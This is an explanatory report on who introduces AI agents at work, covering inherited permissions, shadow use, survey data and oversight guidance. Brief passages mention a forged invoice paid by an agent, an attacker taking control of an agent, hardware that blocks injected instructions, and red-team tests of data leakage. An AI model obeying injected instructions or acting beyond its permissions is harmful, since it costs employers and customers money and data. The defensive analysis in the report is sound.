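# Who initiates the use of AI agents at work, and what that means for oversight and accountability

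## How AI agents enter a workplace

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an e-mail account. People use agents at work to write and test software, draft documents, analyse data and handle correspondence. Agents enter a workplace in two main ways. Some workers start using them on their own, with or without their employer's knowledge, and some employers choose an agent and require staff to use it. Both involve delegation, which means handing a task to an agent while a person or organisation remains accountable for the result.

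People disagree about how much it matters who introduces an AI agent at work. Some favour leaving the choice to workers, and others favour deployment by the employer. A third view is that the agent's permissions and the worker's incentives matter more than who chose it. Most of the survey evidence covers AI tools in general, including chatbots, so it only partly applies to agents.

### From chatbot to agent

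A chatbot returns text, and the person who reads it decides what to do next. An agent can take the next step itself, such as sending an e-mail it drafted, so a bad e-mail can go out before anyone reviews it.

Agents are technically different because they run in a loop. A program sends the user's request to a language model, along with a list of available tools. The model responds with an action to take, such as opening a file or searching a mailbox. The program executes that action and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next action, until the task is finished or someone stops it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. By this definition, a home-made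 script of a few dozen lines is as much an agent as a commercial product is.

Chatbots and agents overlap in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, with Codex, its agent for coding and office work. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. Survey questions about chatbots or agents will therefore not fully separate agent use from plain conversation.

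The tools that agents use have also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks 177,436 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. Over 16 months, tools that make changes, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads of the programs that supply these tools, as Canale and Soulis note, so the shift describes programmers better than other office workers.

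### Inherited permissions

An agent needs access to files, accounts and systems to act, and it often gets that access through the account or role of the worker who uses it. Access rights gained this way are called inherited permissions.

In the simplest case, a worker logs in to a laptop and starts an agent. The operating system normally treats the agent like any other program the worker runs, so the agent can open the files and run the commands that the worker can. Canale and Soulis quote a warning in the MCP documentation that a tool server on the user's own machine "runs with your user account permissions".

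Administrators of company systems usually assign permissions by role. For example, an accounts clerk might be able to view invoices and enter payments up to a limit, while a manager can approve larger sums. An agent that works in the clerk's browser session has the permissions of the clerk's role and the same payment limit.

Online services commonly use access tokens to grant agents access. When a worker connects an agent to a mailbox, for example, the mail service lists the access the agent is requesting. If the worker accepts, the service issues a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request instead of a password. The token covers particular kinds of access, such as reading or sending mail, and can keep working after the worker goes home, until it expires or someone revokes it.

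Some workers skip these mechanisms and share their passwords directly. The access-management company Okta commissioned a survey of 492 knowledge workers, *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), in which 16% said they had shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool or agent in the previous six months.

In all these cases, the agent's access rights match the worker's job, which is broader than the agent's task. A clerk who wants an agent to sort invoices may also give it the power to delete mail. An employer can avoid this by giving the agent its own account with narrower rights, but only if the employer knows the agent exists.

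### Four decisions

Starting to use an AI agent at work involves four decisions: whether to use an agent at all, which tool to use, what access to grant it, and which task to set. Different people can make these decisions, and there are four common ways to divide them.

| Decision | Shadow use | Permitted use | Encouraged use | Required use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use an agent | Worker | Worker | Worker, with a push from the employer | Employer |
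| Which tool | Worker | Worker, within the employer's rules | Usually the employer | Employer |
| What access | Worker, out of the worker's own rights | Worker, within limits the employer sets | Employer and worker together | Employer |
| Which task | Worker | Worker | Worker | Employer, or the worker under a usage target |

In worker-initiated use, the worker chooses the agent, whether or not the employer allows it. This becomes shadow use when the employer has not approved it or does not know about it, a name taken from "shadow IT", an older term for technology that staff adopt without the IT department's approval. In employer-mandated deployment, the employer selects the agent and requires staff to use it. Some employers also set a usage target, a minimum amount of AI use that they track, such as 200 queries. Encouraged use falls between worker-initiated and mandated use, because the employer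 typically picks the tool but the worker may decline it.

Take a clerk in the accounts department of a building-supplies firm, who spends each morning matching suppliers' invoices to orders and entering the payments.

In the shadow version, the clerk pays for an agent privately, connects it to the work mailbox and lets it enter payments through a browser that is already logged in to the accounting system. Nobody else at the firm knows. The clerk makes all four decisions, although the firm had already set the outer limit of the agent's access when it gave the clerk's account the right to enter payments.

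Now suppose the firm publishes a list of three approved agents and a rule that none of them may enter payments. The clerk picks one to match the invoices and enters the payments by hand. If the clerk later lets the agent enter payments, that is shadow use, even though the tool is approved.

A firm that encourages agents might buy licences for one product and run a training day. Its IT staff connect the agent to the mailbox and the accounting system in advance, and a clerk's manager praises colleagues who use it. The clerk can still ignore the agent, though the manager will think somewhat less of them for it.

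A firm can require employees to use agents in two ways. It may set a target, such as ten agent tasks a week, and let the clerk choose the tasks, which gives the clerk a reason to hand over work that would have been quicker to do by hand. Or it may rebuild the process so that every invoice goes to the agent first and the clerk sees only the ones it flags, in which case the clerk no longer chooses what to give the agent.

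The agent can enter payments in every version except the permitted one, and it uses the clerk's access rights to do so unless the firm has given it a separate account. Agents introduced in opposite ways can therefore end up with the same access.

### Oversight and accountability

Oversight is a person's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. A person can have some of these abilities and lack another. For example, a manager with a complete log of an agent's payments may not know the suppliers well enough to spot a wrong payment. A clerk who does know them may not see the payment until a day after the money has left. Verification is narrower than oversight. It is the effort a person spends checking an agent's output or actions, and a person with every means of oversight may still spend none.

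Accountability, the duty to explain a result and bear its consequences, can rest on the worker, the employer or both. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, so a firm may owe compensation for a clerk's error even if it also disciplines the clerk. But blame inside an organisation need not match legal liability. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

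Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice. Three questions then arise, whichever route brought the agent in:

- Who notices that it has failed?
- Was anyone still checking its work?
- Who answers for the loss?

When a clerk uses an agent to process invoices without telling the firm, nobody else knows to monitor it. The whole firm knows about the agent if it rebuilds the process around one, but the clerk may then never see the invoice.

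### How common each route is

Surveys show which AI tools people use and who supplies them more reliably than they show who decided to use them. In the United States, similar shares of workers now use AI and say their employer has adopted it. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports workplace research by the polling company Gallup, which found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026. It also found that 47% said their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier, while one in five did not know whether it had. These figures cover AI of any kind, not only agents.

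*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on where workers get their AI tools. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne funded the study, and the university's researchers conducted it independently. The workplace findings come from a smaller group of more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools that their employer provided, and 18% used public tools that they paid for. Respondents could give several answers, so at least 12% used both free public tools and their employer's.

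A US survey found a similar split using a different method. In March 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 373 people who used AI for work whether their employer paid for it or provided it (Ipsos, 2026). Half used only a personal subscription or no subscription, 33% used a service from their employer, and 11% used both. In total, 44% used an employer's tool, close to the 42% in the global study. The survey used a probability sample, which means that Ipsos recruited people by random selection rather than from volunteers.

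Who pays for a tool is still weak evidence of who wanted it. *AI is a common workplace tool* (Epoch AI, 2026), an analysis of the same survey, reports that 76% of employed AI users with an employer's subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of people who paid for their own subscription and 38% of people who used free versions. Epoch AI leaves two explanations open. Employers may have brought about the heavier use by buying subscriptions, or heavy users may have asked their employers to pay, in which case the purchase only confirmed a choice workers had already made.

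#### Use without approval

Gillespie and colleagues also asked workers who used AI how they used it. 44% said they had broken their employer's policies or guidelines in using it, and 61% said they had avoided revealing their use. These totals include people who did so only rarely (13% and 19% of respondents, respectively). Excluding them, 31% broke policy and 42% hid their use at least sometimes.

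Neither number measures shadow use, because a worker can break policy with an approved tool by entering customer data, and can hide legitimate use to take credit for the result. Much use is also neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden, because the rules are missing or unclear. When employees were asked about generative AI, 41% reported a policy or guidance, 6% reported a ban, 34% said there was neither, and 19% did not know. Of the AI users, 56% had used a tool at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

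Two companies that sell access controls have measured the use of unapproved AI tools more directly. 1Password (2025) commissioned a survey of 5,200 desk-based knowledge workers in six countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shadow AI* (2025) reports that 27% had used AI tools their company had not authorised, and 37% did not always follow its AI policies. 1Password's press release leads with the North American figures, 25% and 33%. In March 2026, Okta found that 52% of the knowledge workers it surveyed had at some time used an AI tool without explicit approval, and 24% did so regularly.

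Part of the gap arises because Okta surveyed only people who had used AI in the previous three months. Differences between countries suggest that it has other causes too. The two surveys nearly agree on Germany (27% in 1Password's, 32% in Okta's) and France (27% and 31%), but they are far apart on the United States (25% and 67%). Okta drew 23% of its respondents from the US. If that share was the same among workers as among the executives it also surveyed, its US figure is based on little more than a hundred workers. A sample that small could easily be unrepresentative, and both companies have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The safest reading is that between a quarter and a half of knowledge workers have used an unapproved AI tool at least once. These figures do not show how many of those tools were agents.

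#### Use of agents

Estimates of agent use depend heavily on how "agent" is defined. Okta surveyed knowledge workers who used AI and reports that 68% of them used agents, more than the 62% who used chatbots. But its questions gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent, and many people use Copilot as a chat assistant, so the 68% is best taken as an upper limit for this group.

Usage records, unlike surveys, don't depend on what respondents think an agent is. Johnston and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI, some as paid contractors, analysed the company's data up to June 2026. Among people active on ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, under 1% of those on personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those on business and enterprise accounts. Inside OpenAI, which strongly supports Codex use and places no limit on it, almost all active staff used it every week. The number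 of weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold since January, so the June shares probably understate use at the end of the year.

This is the opposite of the pattern for AI tools in general, where free public products lead. Johnston and colleagues suggest that an agent might depend more on the organisation because its value rests on access to the relevant files and systems, management's expectations, the skills of the workforce and some process for reviewing the work. A chatbot, by contrast, needs only a browser. The comparison is limited as evidence of how agents enter a workplace. Personal accounts include people who never use them for work, and if there are enough of these accounts, a share below 1% could be more people than 17.3% of business users. A business account also shows that the employer supplied the agent, but it doesn't show whether the employer permitted, encouraged or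 required its use.

Worker-initiated use is easier to find among programmers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that provides tools to an agent. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. A developer who installs a server has equipped an agent to act, but counting installations does not measure how often the agent does so.

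Delegation to AI has also spread beyond programming. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of a probability sample of 1,106 employed adults. In the survey, 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. The question covered chatbots as well as agents.

### Employer requirements

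Employers widely encourage AI use. In the 1Password survey, 73% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that, among employees whose organisations already used AI, 54% in advanced economies and 73% in emerging ones agreed that their organisation encouraged its use. Neither result distinguishes a suggestion from an instruction.

The evidence for outright requirements comes from individual companies. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo to staff that made AI use a basic expectation of every employee and added questions about it to performance reviews. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in a podcast interview that he had given the company's engineers a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing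 so. Amazon has set a target for AI use. These cases show that some large technology companies moved from encouraging AI use to requiring it, but not how many other employers have done the same.

They also concern AI tools broadly, and some of these tools have changed while keeping the same names. GitHub Copilot, one of the products Coinbase had licensed, at first suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject. It now also has an agent mode that can edit files and run commands. If an employer requires such a product, its staff may therefore delegate whole tasks under a rule written for an assistant, without anyone having reconsidered what the product can access.

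## The case for leaving the choice to workers

People who use an AI product every day may notice its new abilities before the people who wrote the rules for using it do. This is one reason to let the person doing a task decide whether to delegate it. The broader argument rests on that person's knowledge of the work.

### The argument from task knowledge

Workers know their own tasks in more detail than managers or software suppliers do, so they know which of an agent's outputs they could check. They also bear the consequences of errors, because they have to redo the work or explain what went wrong. If a tool keeps failing, they can stop using it, unless someone requires them to use it.

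Suppose the clerk at the building-supplies firm knows that one supplier charges for pallets and refunds the charge later, so its invoices never match its orders. An agent that flags mismatches would be useless for that supplier and fine for the others. The clerk can have the agent check the other suppliers' invoices, and take back any supplier's invoices that the agent starts getting wrong. A manager would need to learn these details before writing a rule that worked as well.

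Choosing to use an agent also involves deciding how much authority to give it. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers give AI, draws on earlier work that treats delegation as a decision about authority rather than use. A developer may want an agent's advice on a design without wanting it to make the change. A general rule for or against "AI use" doesn't make this distinction, but a worker can make it for each task.

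Parts of the argument are weaker in some workplaces. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person using an AI system is not always the one who chose its level of autonomy or who bears responsibility for the consequences. If a worker's mistakes surface months later in another department, the worker may never be affected by them.

It is also harder to stop using an agent than a chatbot. Canale and Soulis note that agents write and schedule scripts and start tool servers. A scheduled script can keep running after the worker stops using the agent that wrote it.

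Task knowledge also helps with only some of the decisions in adopting an agent. Knowing the suppliers helps the clerk decide whether to use an agent and for which invoices, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the agent's maker stores the firm's data or how much access to the accounting system is safe.

### How 13 junior developers decide

Inexperienced workers are a hard case for this argument because they have the least task knowledge. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior software developers in Brazil about generative AI. Participants decided whether to use it mainly by considering whether they could check the result, which mattered more than the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One junior engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

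The participants, who were beginners, typically used AI for page layouts, simple database operations, automated tests and syntax they had forgotten. They handled software architecture, infrastructure settings and business rules (the logic specific to a company, such as how it calculates a fee) themselves. They described relying on AI least for the work they understood least.

Two of them had broken their own rule. An intern used AI to add Google Maps to a program without understanding how the connection worked, asked a colleague to review it, and still felt uneasy. A junior developer at a financial technology company let AI write a business rule without fully understanding it. The client noticed an error, and the team had to roll back operations.

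The second developer was one of three participants whose deadlines had already been set on the assumption that they would use AI. This fits the idea that pressure from employers leads people to delegate work they can't check. But it is a single case, and the intern worked at a company that allowed AI without requiring it.

The study can show that some junior developers reason this way, and how they explain it, but it is too small to show how common the habit is. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn, mostly in one region of Brazil, and a single researcher analysed the interviews. The participants were also describing their own behaviour, perhaps too favourably. Nearly all said that AI creates dependence in general, but nearly all denied being dependent on it themselves.

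The interviews covered generative AI broadly and included little about agents, though the engineer quoted above described setting several agents to work on five or six tasks and reviewing the results afterwards. Reviewing afterwards works for unreleased code, but not for a payment that an agent has already sent.

Most participants in Bastos and Ribeiro's study also said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and making mistakes. If they are right, delegation could weaken the judgement workers need to decide what to delegate, and the argument from task knowledge would become less convincing the longer people used AI.

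### What research on shadow IT found

Employees were adopting technology without approval long before generative AI. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 studies of the practice. The table gives the share of these studies that discussed each of the main causes, benefits and risks. These are not shares of employees.

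| Theme | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| **Causes** | |
| Official systems fall short | 41% |
| The IT department and other departments are out of step | 41% |
| Employees' motivation or colleagues' example | 30% |
| The IT department is slow | 21% |
| **Benefits** | |
| Higher productivity | 33% |
| More innovation | 25% |
| **Risks** | |
| Weak security or privacy | 33% |
| Loss of control | 22% |
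| Dependence on the few people who run the system | 15% |

Much of this supports the case for worker choice, since employees often adopted tools when the official ones did not meet their needs. But workers may not know the risks of the tools they choose, even if they understand their work well. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, all ten IT managers interviewed mentioned security threats, while only four of the ten business managers were concerned about security.

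Better official tools may not be enough to stop employees from using unapproved ones either. Another study in the review found that employees who used unapproved systems and those who didn't considered the official system equally useful. The review is more informative about why people use unapproved systems than about how often each reason applies, because 63 of the 107 studies were qualitative and 22 had no empirical data.

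Some unapproved systems turn out to be worth keeping. Canale and Soulis cite a study of what happened to 27 hidden systems after companies found them. The companies kept 12, transferring four to the IT department and leaving eight with the departments that had been running them. They replaced another 11 and shut down the remaining four without a replacement.

The systems that companies replaced or shut down usually had both technical faults and other problems, such as dependence on one developer or supplier. The researchers relied on people willing to discuss the systems, so the proportions may not be typical. A company also can't make any of these choices until it finds the system.

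Workers' reasons for adopting unapproved tools probably apply to agents too, but the risks are different. Many of the older tools were spreadsheets, databases and other programs that did what someone had set them up to do. An error in a spreadsheet usually does harm only when a person relies on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake.

### Whether bans work

If workers adopt tools to meet real needs, a ban leaves those needs unmet. Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban on shadow IT seems unreasonable given its benefits, although a ban may make sense for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, cites researchers who see unapproved AI use as a way around obstacles rather than as malice, some of whom also argue that restrictive rules can encourage informal use.

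*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) presents a model that appears to quantify this. The model covers employees' personal accounts with tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, not agents specifically. It has five levels of governance, from a simple ban to a full set of controls, and counts how many of seven types of technical control a company uses, such as web filters and software that stops confidential data from leaving the company.

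The model then estimates how much of the protection in standard AI risk frameworks a company can't enforce. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of the frameworks' nominal coverage is enforceable when employees use their own accounts, which gives a starting gap of about 0.77. Technical controls reduce it:

remaining gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of controls in use)

The gap falls to about 0.08 with all seven controls but stays at 0.77 with a ban. The paper concludes that a ban leaves risk close to the baseline.

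The model produces this result because its ban level has no technical controls, so the formula returns the starting gap whether employees obey the ban or ignore it. If a company enforced its ban with a web filter, the filter would count as one control and the formula would give a gap of about 0.67. Bello and Hastings acknowledge that they assumed many of the model's values and that it shows a direction rather than a measured effect. The model is therefore not evidence that workers get around bans.

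Samsung allowed employees to use ChatGPT in 2023, and within about 20 days three engineers had entered confidential material, including source code. The company then banned it. Bello and Hastings, who cite the case, argue that the ban did nothing about the engineers' reasons for using it. But the leak happened while employees were free to use ChatGPT, so the case also counts against leaving the choice to workers.

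### What unions and policy groups ask for

Unions also argue that workers know their own tasks best, but they want workers to have a collective say. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of principles from the largest federation of unions in the United States, states that working people know what they need from day to day better than "a distant engineer, software developer or senior executive". The federation wants employers to negotiate with workers before adopting new technology. It also wants workers to be able to use their professional judgement to override AI decisions without retaliation, especially where safety is at stake.

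National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* (2024) makes a similar demand in health care. The union wants nurses to be free to override AI when clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or dismissal. It also says workers and patients should have the right to refuse to take part in data collection and worker surveillance.

Policy groups focus more on bargaining power. *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, a joint project of the Economic Policy Institute and three other organisations, argues that most workers find it very hard to bargain over AI at work or opt out of AI-powered management. It recommends stronger collective bargaining rights, disclosure of monitoring and automated decision systems, and a ban on using AI to fire or discipline workers without human involvement.

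Tanya L. Goldman, a former federal labour official, made similar recommendations to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman*, 2026). Goldman called for workers to have the power to shape how employers design and introduce AI, and for humans to oversee significant decisions about workers.

These proposals would give workers a say, but not necessarily an individual choice. A union could negotiate a ban on agents that would also bind a clerk who wanted to use one. The proposals also deal mainly with AI that employers use to schedule, monitor or discipline staff, rather than agents that workers use for their own tasks. Still, if an employer required staff to use an agent, a right to override it could let a clerk stop a suspicious payment without fear of punishment.

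The AFL-CIO's 2026 poll found broad support for its principles. The poll surveyed 1,588 people, according to Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA*. According to the AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, more than nine in ten supported most of the protections, including requirements for training, transparency and accountability, and 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring their work. Among those currently working, only 7% said their employer had disclosed how or when it used AI to monitor their work, and 70% said it had not.

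The federation has a stake in these results, and people tend to agree when a pollster asks whether they want more protection. The published findings, which concern protections and trust in institutions, show that workers want a say in how employers use AI, but do not show whether workers want to choose their own agents.

### When workers' interests differ from other people's

The main objection is that a worker's interest in saving time differs from the employer's and the public's interests. A clerk who delegates invoices may gain an hour a day, while the firm pays for any mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a fully rational worker may delegate more and check less than is best for the institution.

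Sometimes the people at risk have no part in the decision to use AI. Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 case in which an employee of a US community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank considered the event serious enough to report to the securities regulator, then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data.

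One reply is that requiring AI use leaves the conflict in place and can add another, because a usage target rewards needless use. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines whether staff at one firm used AI just to meet a 200-query requirement. Another reply is that workers can choose what to delegate and remain accountable for the result. The employer can still set standards for the finished work and limit what an agent may do. For example, in one version of the clerk's firm, staff may choose an agent but the firm forbids it to enter payments.

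This reply is most convincing when mistakes show up quickly and affect the person who delegated the work. It is weaker when the harm falls on customers or patients, or takes months to appear. In those cases, the argument for letting workers stop an agent is stronger than the argument for letting them introduce one. The right to override that nurses are asking for is a right to stop an agent.

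## The case for deployment by the employer

A worker who can stop an agent can usually stop it only for themselves. If thirty people at a firm use the same agent and it starts misreading invoices, each of them has to notice and react separately, unless someone has the authority to turn it off for everyone.

The main argument for deployment by the employer is that overseeing agents takes authority over shared systems and other people's accounts, which an employer has and an individual worker usually lacks. Even a clerk who understands every invoice and checks every payment might be unable to see what a colleague's agent is doing, change permissions in the accounting system or keep records that the firm can rely on later.

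### What an organisation can do

Oversight starts with knowing which agents exist. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a central system issue an identity to each agent, track its permissions, and tie each identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A firm with such an inventory can find and remove agents that nobody needs any more. A clerk can keep a list too, but it covers only the clerk's own agents and may be lost when the clerk changes jobs.

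An employer can also limit an agent's access more firmly than an employee can. The clerk can tell an agent never to enter payments, but the agent may not follow the instruction, and each colleague will word it differently. An administrator can instead give the agent an account that cannot enter payments. For riskier actions, IMDA recommends building the limit into the system rather than relying on instructions.

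One of the framework's case studies describes Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything outside it, whether the cause is a mistake by the agent or an attacker's instructions.

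Some tests of an agent require accounts with different access rights, so an employee with only one login can't run them. City Developments Limited, a property company in Singapore, has an internal agent that answers questions about the business. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether it would reveal figures to people who had no right to see them. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about other parts of the business, such as a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

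Organisations can also introduce an agent in stages. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave two coding agents to its own staff in October 2025, partly because it could train this smaller group. It kept the agents off critical systems and did not let them connect to MCP servers while it set up central logging and tested a controlled way of connecting to outside tools. It then began extending the agents to other agencies.

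An employer can also assign a second person to review an agent's work. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review is practical. An agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and a qualified engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A worker acting alone could sort tasks in the same way, but couldn't provide another person to approve fixes or audit the results.

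A firm can also collect reports of errors. Thirty clerks might each correct one odd payment without suspecting the agent, but a manager who received all thirty reports would suspect it and could have its access revoked across the firm. If an attacker has taken control of an agent, restarting it may not be enough. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* recommends rebuilding the agent's environment from a version known to be safe, along with its stored memory and connected services where relevant. A clerk could reinstall the agent but probably wouldn't have the rights to restore the connected services.

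An employer that deploys agents can still use what workers know about their tasks. Walton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*, describes companies where committees of staff from IT, legal, human resources and operations review each AI tool before launch. Some of these committees include employee representatives. Walton, a lawyer who advises employers, was telling a committee of the US House of Representatives what the best companies do with AI in general. The testimony does not show how many companies review tools this way, or whether they do so for agents.

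### The same agent on two accounts

Suppose a criminal sends the building-supplies firm an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but gives a different bank account. The clerk's agent pays it. Three weeks later the real supplier asks for its money, and the firm appoints an investigator.

The investigator could learn very different things depending on whether the clerk or the firm deployed the agent. In one version of the case, the clerk uses a private agent through the clerk's own login. In the other, the firm runs the same agent through a separate account, logs its actions centrally and requires the clerk to approve any payment to new bank details. The clerk approved this payment without looking closely.

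| Investigator's question | Private account | Managed account |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered the payment? | The accounting log names the clerk, even though the agent did it | The log names the agent and the clerk it was working for |
| What did the agent read? | The invoice is in the mailbox, but the firm has no record of how the agent used it | The log lists the invoice and every other file the agent opened |
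| What were its instructions? | They are in the clerk's private account, unless the clerk has deleted them | The firm has a copy, with the version of the agent in use that day |
| Did anyone approve the payment? | Only the clerk can say | The log gives the approver's name, the time and what the request showed |
| Did it make other bad payments? | Someone has to go through every payment under the clerk's name | A search of the agent's payments to new bank details gives a short list |

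The private agent's maker might store a full history of each task. But the maker's contract is with the clerk, so the firm would probably need the clerk's help to get that history, and the clerk could be facing dismissal. IMDA recommends that organisations make it impossible to delete the records of an agent's failures.

Even the managed log wouldn't fully show why the agent paid. It could include the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, but IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions.

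The separate account and the central log produce the better records, regardless of who chose the agent. If the firm supplied an agent that worked through the clerk's login, the accounting system would still record the clerk as the user. This is why IMDA advises organisations to create separate accounts for agents instead of letting them reuse personal credentials, as The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026) reports.

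The comparison also doesn't show that the firm should make the clerk use an agent. It supports a rule that any agent that works on the accounts must run through the managed system, and a clerk who preferred to match invoices by hand could follow that rule. An employer might still require use because few staff take up an optional tool, but the purpose would be to get value from the agent rather than to oversee it.

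### Unapproved AI in critical infrastructure

Companies that run power grids and water supplies have especially strong reasons to keep records, because regulators expect them to explain incidents. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* examines how unapproved AI affects their ability to do so. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute funded the study.

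The paper defines shadow AI as the informal, unsanctioned use of advanced AI outside an organisation's established controls. The main risk it describes is "assurance erosion", a gradual loss of the ability to monitor systems, check that controls work and show who was responsible for a decision. This can happen even when the AI makes no mistakes. If an engineer uses a private chatbot account to draft an accurate report to the regulator, the operator may still be unable to show later how the engineer produced it or what data went into it.

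Interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators described shadow AI as common. The other operator reported none, which it credited to blocking all unapproved tools early. At one operator, software that checks for confidential data leaving the company raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. At another, staff breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. The researchers found no major incidents.

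All this evidence concerns chatbots and similar tools. No interviewee reported a shadow agent, and one said of unapproved use, "It's just chat". But the researchers interviewed managers, who may not know what their staff run. One manager said staff had built their own AI systems to search internal documents, and that management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Shadow agents could go unnoticed in the same way, and detecting them is itself a problem.

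The paper therefore supports the case for employer deployment mainly by extension from chatbots to agents. An operator can at least ask an engineer what they did with a chatbot's answer. If an unapproved agent changed a record, the engineer might not know about it, so the lack of a log would matter more.

The interviews also showed that an employer can lose track of the AI in its own systems even if ordinary staff use only approved products, which weakens the case for deployment by the employer. Several managers said that suppliers had added AI features to approved products without the operator reviewing them first. One complained that suppliers change the underlying model whenever they want. Administrators with extensive access rights also installed tools without seeking approval.

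### What guidance asks of employers

IMDA revised its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework assigns most of the work to the organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access, product teams test and monitor the agents, and security teams set the basic protections. Under the framework, organisations should require human approval for actions that are high-risk or hard to reverse, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. They should also check the reviewers, for instance by tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond.

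Individual users have a smaller role. They should use agents responsibly, attend training, follow the organisation's policies and report problems promptly. The organisation should tell them what an agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact if it malfunctions. It may also let them require approval for additional actions, such as purchases above a certain amount. Staff who build agents into their own work should learn how agents commonly fail and keep enough skill to do critical tasks themselves if the agent is unavailable.

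A smaller role can still carry a lot of responsibility. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore has a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. One team builds and monitors the system, and another advises on risk. The people who use the drafts didn't design the system, but they are the last safeguard because they must check the drafts for accuracy and approve them.

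Users have a much larger role when they install agents themselves. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people control through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. IMDA's case study notes that it has limited built-in security controls and that users should be prepared to add safeguards themselves. A clerk who ran it privately would have to handle the firm's security as well as its accounts. The framework advises against installing it on work or personal devices that contain sensitive data, or using it as supplied in systems that handle financial transactions.

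Six security agencies in five countries issued joint guidance in the same month. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and sets out practices for designing, developing and deploying agents securely. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency among the six, lists "accountability gaps" among the new cybersecurity risks of agents. The agencies thus treat unclear responsibility as a security problem for organisations to address when preparing for deployment, not only after an incident.

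Both documents are guidance, separate from the legal duties of employers that deploy agents. IMDA mostly describes what organisations "should consider", so a firm can endorse the framework and apply little of it.

### Controls that exist only on paper

The obvious objection is that many employers may not follow their own policies for overseeing agents. Walton advises employers to "build the process, follow the process, and document the process", but a firm could document a process it doesn't follow. The companies in Singapore's framework contributed their own case studies, which mostly describe controls without measuring how often the controls fail.

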